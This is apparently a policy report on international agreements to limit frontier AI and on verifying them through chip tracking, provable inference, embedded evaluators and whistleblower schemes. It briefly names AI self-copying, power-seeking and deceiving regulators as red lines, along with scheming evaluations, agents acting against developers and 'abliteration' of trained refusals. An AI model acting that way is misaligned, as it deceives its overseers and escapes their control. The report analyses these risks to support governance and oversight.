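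Rivals can also limit things that fail the test. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted nuclear missiles, but they agreed to cut them because each preferred that both sides have fewer. Such agreements are harder to keep, because each side would gain by cheating.

### Technical work that rivals could share

Governments that want the same limit still have to work out how to define and test for it, and doing this together could help a rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four dangers of joint research. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets about other technologies, or let the rival plant a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

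They consider it less risky to cooperate on methods of verifying claims about AI and on shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations carry more risk. For example, to study how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need detailed knowledge of it, which no government wants to give a rival.

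This makes biology an awkward case. Rivals may readily agree that no model should help terrorists make a pathogen, but a good test of that ability could reveal what each country knows about biological weapons. If each ran its own secret tests, neither would know whether the other was applying the same threshold. They could share tests that use harmless stand-ins, as the laboratory trial described earlier did, but these would measure the danger less directly.

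A leading country can also share safety technology with its rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could similarly share techniques that stop an AI system from copying itself without approval. But some AI safety techniques also make models more useful, and a country that wants to stay ahead will hesitate to share those.

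### What each side has written

The closest thing to a common list comes from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese researchers, produced five "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. Under these, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
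- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They were not speaking for their governments.

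China's main official document on AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, make cyberattacks easier, and eventually escape human control. It is guidance rather than law, and it sets no test score that a model must stay below.

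Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more detailed Chinese document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It resembles the American companies' policies, with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark intolerable risk, but it does not bind any company.

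In the United States, the White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An executive order of June 2026 went further by creating a threshold for "covered models". According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, the order gives the government a voluntary early look at these models, and the threshold is classified.

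| Capability | Scientists' red lines | Chinese government framework | Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping to make weapons of mass destruction | Yes | Yes, and missiles | Biological and chemical | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Autonomous attacks that do serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Escaping human control | Yes, including self-copying | Yes, mainly as a future risk | Yes | No public line |
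| Manipulation | Only deceiving designers and regulators | Yes, including threats to social order | Yes | Mainly foreign influence through rivals' systems |

All four name weapons and cyberattacks. They differ over manipulation, as the shared-fear test predicts, because each government worries about the other's propaganda and neither wants limits on its own messages. They also differ, surprisingly, over loss of control. Chinese official guidance names this danger more plainly than American federal policy does, although California's law covers it.

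It is also easier to agree on a list of dangerous capabilities than on the level at which each becomes unacceptable. The scientists would forbid "substantial" help with weapons, but they did not say how testers should measure it. The United States may have a precise threshold, but China is not allowed to see it and so cannot adopt or check it.

### What governments have signed

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Other companies joined later. The commitments did not name any capability, and each company could set its own thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries, including the United States but not China, and the European Union signed a separate statement. It listed AI evading human oversight and AI helping with chemical and biological weapons as examples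 of severe risks.

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission signed it, as did leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

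The Call proposes mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts and shared reports of serious incidents. It also proposes a new international body under the United Nations, which would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. This would be a new use for thresholds, because crossing one would start a negotiation between governments rather than only oblige a company to add safeguards. But Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds.

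Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone. So did nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The United States and China again did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The text, published in full in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control.

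The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The developers promise to set up ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, which would cover a case like the Hugging Face attack. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of removing a model's trained refusals. The Declaration sets no threshold. The promised common evaluations could supply the measurements that the Call's thresholds would need, but neither document connects the evaluations to the thresholds.

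### The talks between Washington and Beijing

US and Chinese officials held a separate dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

President Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Progress had at first looked unlikely. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Trump had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

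Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who worries that AI agents could get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The channel may not work well in a crisis like this unless both sides know what to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

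Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the commitment in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering only the launch of a "major military operation". An autonomous drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but might comply with the second.

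The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to China's state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's statement could cover much more than military decisions, but it commits neither country to anything an outsider could check. Observers expect Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

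| Agreement | Who took part | Who did not | Capability named | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul companies' commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Most Chinese developers | None | Each company sets its own |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Help with chemical and biological weapons; evading oversight | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | No list of capabilities to limit | Proposed but not specified |
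| US–China channel, September 2026 | US and China | Everyone else | None | No public definition of an incident |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | US, China, Google, Meta | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; loss of control | None |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | US and China | Everyone else | Military action without human involvement | "Major" has no public definition |

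### A capability limit for missiles

States have used a capability threshold before. In 1987, the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to restrict exports. Its strictest controls apply to rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance was enough to reach important targets in a regional war. Members almost always refuse to export these systems.

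A limit based on capability suited missiles better than one based on purpose, because a rocket that launches satellites can be nearly identical to one that carries a warhead, and a buyer could always claim to have a peaceful space programme. Range and payload are also physical quantities that engineers can calculate from a design.

The limit still needed careful wording, because a missile flies farther with a lighter load. In the early 1990s, China sold Pakistan M-11 missiles, which in their standard form carried about 800 kilograms just under 300 kilometres but could exceed the limit with a 500-kilogram warhead. In 1994 China agreed with the United States to judge missiles by their "inherent capability", meaning the most they could do rather than what the seller advertised. AI testers face the same problem when a developer reports how well a model performs with little elicitation.

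China applied to join in 2004, but the existing members have never admitted it. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea also stayed outside, as did Israel, although Israel promised to follow the rules. North Korea sold missiles and missile technology to Iran and Pakistan. The regime made missile programmes slower and more expensive and helped to end Argentina's Condor project, but it could not stop suppliers who refused to take part. Commercial rivalry also weakened it. In 2020 the United States relaxed its export restrictions on slower drones, partly because China was already selling armed drones to countries that American companies could not supply.

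The 1994 agreement is encouraging for AI because a rival accepted a capability limit without joining the group that wrote it. But AI models differ from missiles. The computing power needed for a given AI capability may fall by two-thirds each year, while the weight of a simple warhead does not fall that fast. Anyone can also copy a model's files, whereas a country has to build or buy each missile, so an export regime for AI would have to work before a developer published a model.

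The missile regime also restricts only what members sell, not what they build for themselves. A limit on developing AI would be closer to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the leading naval powers capped the weight of their warships and the size of their guns. The treaty held back battleship construction for over a decade, but competition moved to cruisers, which had looser limits, and some countries exceeded the permitted weights. A limit on one measure of AI could likewise move competition to whatever it left out.

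### A purpose limit for chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The definition depends on purpose because a ban on every chemical that can kill would be unworkable. Such a ban would include chlorine, which killed soldiers in the First World War but which cities need to make drinking water safe.

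Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, though Egypt and North Korea have not, and Israel has signed without ratifying. The treaty defines chemical weapons broadly by their purpose, so it also covers chemicals that nobody had invented when governments wrote it. But a chemical's purpose can change quickly. International investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chlorine as a weapon after Syria joined the treaty in 2013.

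A purpose limit alone would be difficult to apply to AI models. An inspector can ask why a small factory has a thousand tonnes of a chemical, but a single copy of a model can help design both vaccines and pathogens. States could instead use a capability threshold to decide which models need protection, together with a list of permitted purposes to decide who could use them. Vaccine researchers could then work with a model that no government would allow a company to publish.

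### Advantage, distrust and chips

The leading country gives up more than the follower under a common limit, because it loses its lead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries agreed to stop at today's American level, China could keep improving for seven months until it caught up. If the limit were a year beyond today's American models, the United States would reach it in 12 months and China in 19, so the lead would still disappear.

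This objection is serious for a general limit on intelligence, but weaker for a narrow limit on something both sides fear. The United States could agree not to release models that help terrorists make pathogens and still compete in programming, medicine and robotics. A comfortable lead may also make negotiation easier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, believes Trump's confidence in the American lead gives the president more freedom to approve talks, although Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

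Distrust has damaged stronger agreements than any for AI. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear treaty with detailed verification, and accused the United States of not complying. Russia and the United States also accuse each other of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. But governments can sign a treaty without trusting each other if they can catch cheating in time. American and Soviet scientists developed nuclear verification methods together during the Cold War. Distrust is therefore mainly a reason to choose limits that states can check.

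American export controls complicate the talks further. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes both leaders trying to keep the dispute from damaging their relationship.

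Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If export controls preserve that lead, American leaders might feel confident enough to accept limits. But Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to hold China back rather than reduce a shared danger, which could make them less willing to let anyone inspect their chips. The controls could help an agreement if the United States offered to relax them in exchange for safeguards and inspections. The two governments have announced no such exchange so far.

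Other countries could suffer from a catastrophe they had no say in preventing. Singapore, for example, signed the Call in September but became subject to the American chip rule in November. Middle powers do have some influence. The Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and Britain's AI Security Institute already tests leading models. Britain also takes over the G20 presidency after the United States, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement. But countries shut out of a deal can become suppliers outside it, as happened under the missile regime, so rich countries may need to offer access to useful AI in return for cooperation.

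### What a treaty would have to settle

Negotiators would also have to decide when the limits should end, which most proposals leave vague. Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None specified a success that would end the whole treaty. Most dealt instead with countries that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its goal.

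His example is a cap on the computing power used to train an AI system, signed by the NATO countries and China. He compares several conditions for relaxing the cap:

- After a fixed period. This is easy to verify, but the danger may remain, and companies could spend the time preparing to restart.
- After a period without serious AI incidents. This rewards safe behaviour, but systems held below a limit reveal little about what more powerful ones would do. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident deliberately.
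- When experts judge that safety methods are good enough. This follows the danger most closely, but governments may not accept the experts' judgement.
- When countries create a joint AI project. This would reduce the pressure to race, but it would need an extraordinary level of cooperation, and any country whose participation was essential could block it.

Finke recommends a compromise in which the treaty would last five years and create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would have to approve them. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more or let it end. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is a partial precedent, because countries first agreed to study the problem and adopted binding limits later. Finke's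 treaty would impose limits from the start, because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

A country could leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened its interests. Finke has in mind a state outside the treaty that suddenly obtains enough chips to catch up. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so the signatories could respond before the newcomer overtook them. He would leave out this right of withdrawal, which he thinks has caused trouble in other treaties, if every state able to build frontier AI had signed. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

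The weakness of this plan is that a fixed compute cap loosens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the same cap would allow 243 times (3⁵) as much effective training after five years. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under the cap, because researchers would have less computing power for large experiments. But negotiators might still have to lower the cap to keep the danger constant, long before they discussed raising it.

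Finke prefers a compute cap for now because nobody has defined capability levels that a determined cheat could not evade. He suggests that a limit on capabilities themselves, such as self-replication or autonomous cyberattack, might not need conditions for relaxing it, because it would be tied directly to the danger. But a limit on help with biological weapons would probably need such conditions too, as defences improved. Those defences would not justify relaxing a limit on systems that could escape human control, so a treaty that covered both would need a separate condition for each.

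## Checking that others keep to a limit

Any limit on compute or capability needs some way to detect cheating. A penalty deters cheating only if detection is likely, as the example of the two competing companies showed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues similarly argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a government may refuse to limit its own AI if it cannot trust other governments to do the same.

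Capability is hard to check because it is a property of software. A developer can copy a model, hide it from inspectors, or improve it after they leave. Chips and data centres are physical, so inspectors can count them, and training a frontier model takes many chips. Governments may therefore have to check a limit on capability indirectly, through the computing power used to train a model. The table compares this approach with four others.

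| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and data centres | Large facilities and their owners | Small facilities, and what any facility is doing | How much computing power a country has, and where |
| Checking a training run | A run that differs from what the developer declared | Runs on undeclared chips | Possibly the code and data |
| Testing a model in confidence | Dangerous abilities in the model that testers receive | Abilities they fail to bring out, and models they never see | What the model can do |
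| Placing evaluators inside companies | Internal use, incidents and decisions | Everything outside the companies that admit them | Possibly most of what an employee knows |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects and broken promises | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Whatever the whistleblower discloses |

### Counting chips and data centres

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced logic circuits, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could therefore track every new chip from the factory to the data centre.

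Chips that already exist are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to the facilities that house them. It looked only for large data centres and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could probably do better.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip used as a unit by researchers, draws about 10 megawatts and often has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A facility a tenth of that size has cooling equipment much like a hotel's or a hospital's. In the open study behind this estimate, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten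 accept that more effort might reveal smaller facilities.

### Confirming what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are running. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. Researchers have designed cryptographic "proof of training" protocols, which would let a developer prove what it ran while keeping the details private. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

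In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply. The developer first commits to a model by publishing a kind of sealed fingerprint of its parameters. It can then generate a proof for each reply, which anyone can check without seeing the parameters. An evaluator could use this to confirm that customers receive the same model it tested. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

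Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the proofs add about 72 times the computation normally needed to run the model. But an inspector might need to check only a sample. If the developer had to prove one reply in 1,000, chosen by the inspector afterwards, the added computation would be about 7%. If a different model had secretly written 1% of the replies, 1,000 random checks would have a more than 99.99% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

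FlashProve identifies a model but does not measure its abilities, and it cannot show that the developer has no other model. Anthropic also does not guarantee that the published protocol, the formal proofs and the running code match exactly.

### Testing a model in confidence

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies withheld no other information that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions the report identifies.

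This pilot shows that fierce competitors will let the same outsider examine their unreleased models. But all four companies are American and all took part voluntarily. A treaty inspector would also need to confirm that the models it received were the company's most capable, which requires some knowledge of what else the company has trained.

### Evaluators inside companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they can learn about models and decisions that nobody has submitted for review. The pledges that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September began to take effect on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems.

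Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Newer evaluators get less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower investigations and needs approval to publish.

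METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating shows how redactions could weaken a treaty. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat. A rival government given a similarly redacted report would have to trust the evaluator instead of the company.

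That trust depends on the evaluator's independence. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic while reviewing its work. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

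Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has closer ties to the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. Yet Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that the fees may matter little to it, but a foreign government would have good reason to object.

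Public inspectors would avoid some of these conflicts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). An AI treaty would have to go further and require each country to admit inspectors who answer partly to its rival.

### Whistleblowers

Inspectors cannot visit a project they do not know about, but someone who works on it can report it. Scher recommends anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial misconduct 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result. The commission has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

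Employees also need to believe they can speak safely. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, that fear would make a whistleblower scheme less effective.

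### Which part of an agreement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide the enforcement of a limit on computing power into three tasks:

1. **Prevent uncontrolled acquisition.** Every new chip must go to a monitored facility.
2. **Detect capacity outside control.** Inspectors must find the chips that already exist and bring them under monitoring.
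3. **Prevent escape from control.** No monitored facility may break the rules.

They then ask what happens to each task as the compute needed for a violation falls. One proposal they examine is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would also monitor clusters with at least the computing power of 16 H100s.

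The first task remains feasible as the limit falls, because inspectors can track a chip from the factory whatever the size of the cluster it will join. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few relevant factories. The third task also remains feasible, because inspectors monitor every chip individually and can cut the power to a whole facility. A lower limit would require monitoring more organisations, which would be more expensive but not impossible.

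The second task fails first. The table below shows how easily outsiders could find a facility and how long the facility would take to exceed two possible limits. The times are based on the assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum.

| Size of facility, in H100s | Can outsiders find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
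|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very probably, as it is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless somebody is hiding it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Much less reliably | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | Probably not | 289 days | 790 years |

Violations of the proposed agreement would therefore be hard to detect from its first day, because a facility with only 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in a month. Two other proposals set the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, which only a very large facility could reach within a year. This higher limit is easier to enforce but leaves a smaller margin of safety, and its advantage would not last. If training efficiency tripled every year, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in four years, and 10,000 chips could supply that in five weeks.

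Governments could start tracking new chips before they agree on any limit, so that the stock of hidden chips does not grow while they negotiate. If every new chip went to a monitored facility, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest that roughly a million chips might be unaccounted for today.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what either would do after catching the other cheating. Commercial or legal objections could defeat an agreement well before difficulty detecting violations did.

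### Checking limits on research

A compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve, so the proposed agreement would also restrict research that improves them. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and helped write the agreement, examines how governments could verify such restrictions but does not try to settle which research they should forbid.

Research leaves fewer physical traces than training. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed around half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s are half the size of the smallest cluster the agreement would monitor, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small.

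Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to find out which are useful. Inspectors could review the code for every large run on monitored chips and look for undeclared methods. This would make a discovery from a small secret laboratory much harder to use in the largest data centres, though it would not prevent the discovery itself.

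The number of people to watch is also manageable. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who matter. He guesses that making the research illegal would reduce effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative.

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms, of which he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. For companies that declare themselves, he prefers automated reviews of their code and of what their AI systems are doing. Whistleblower schemes and interviews would be easy to set up, but methods that verify what chips are doing still need a lot of development.

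Automated research would weaken the most effective of these mechanisms. A secret project that relied on AI systems would still need chips, but it would have few employees who could report it or answer an inspector's questions. Governments that want to restrict AI research would therefore find it easier to verify a limit before AI does most of the research.

Scher warns that governments that monitor researchers could use that power for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The risk is small for whistleblower rewards but large for software that records everything researchers do on their computers.

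### Are evaluations good enough for a treaty?

Many evaluators are critical of their own field. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

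In 2025, AISI criticized tests for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developer does not want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and had no hypotheses or control conditions.

These are serious objections to a treaty under which inspectors would certify models as safe. They are weaker objections to capability tests with an obvious measure of success, such as whether a model took over a network. If a model succeeds at such a test, a government could reasonably treat that as evidence of a violation, but a model's failure would be only weak evidence of compliance.

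A treaty could therefore rely mainly on counting and monitoring chips, and use evaluations to flag possible violations. Scher suggests something similar. If evaluations showed that models had become unexpectedly capable while a limit was in force, inspectors would have reason to investigate, although the scores alone would not prove cheating. Poor tests would still miss some violations, but a dangerous model would not gain official approval by passing them.

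### What inspection could reveal to a rival

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Reuters' sources also said that both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

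The evidence an inspector needs is often the same information a developer wants to keep secret. An inspector who wants to know why a model improved so quickly needs to see the training methods, which a rival would like to copy. McCandlish used this argument to defend Anthropic's redactions, and a government could make it about a whole country's AI industry.

An inspectorate would also attract thieves. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and had probed its systems in May. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A body that held both American and Chinese secrets would face far more capable attackers.

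Organisations can reduce the danger by limiting who knows what. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses code names for unreleased models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Technical methods could go further by showing inspectors very little except whether a developer complied, but most are not ready.

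| Method | What it would keep secret | Stage of development at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality levels and separate teams | Details that other staff do not need | In use at METR |
| Automated code review that reports only violations | The rest of the code | Companies use similar tools to find bugs, but inspectors would need versions that detect violations |
| Proof that a particular model wrote a reply | The model's parameters | Working prototype, at about 72 times the normal cost |
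| Proof of what a training run did | The model and its training data | Research designs |

Automated code review may offer the best balance, because it could examine a great deal of code while showing inspectors almost none of it. But the inspected country would have to trust that the software was not copying secrets, and its rival would have to trust that it was not missing violations. The two countries would probably have to build and test the software together, as American and Soviet scientists did with methods for verifying nuclear agreements.
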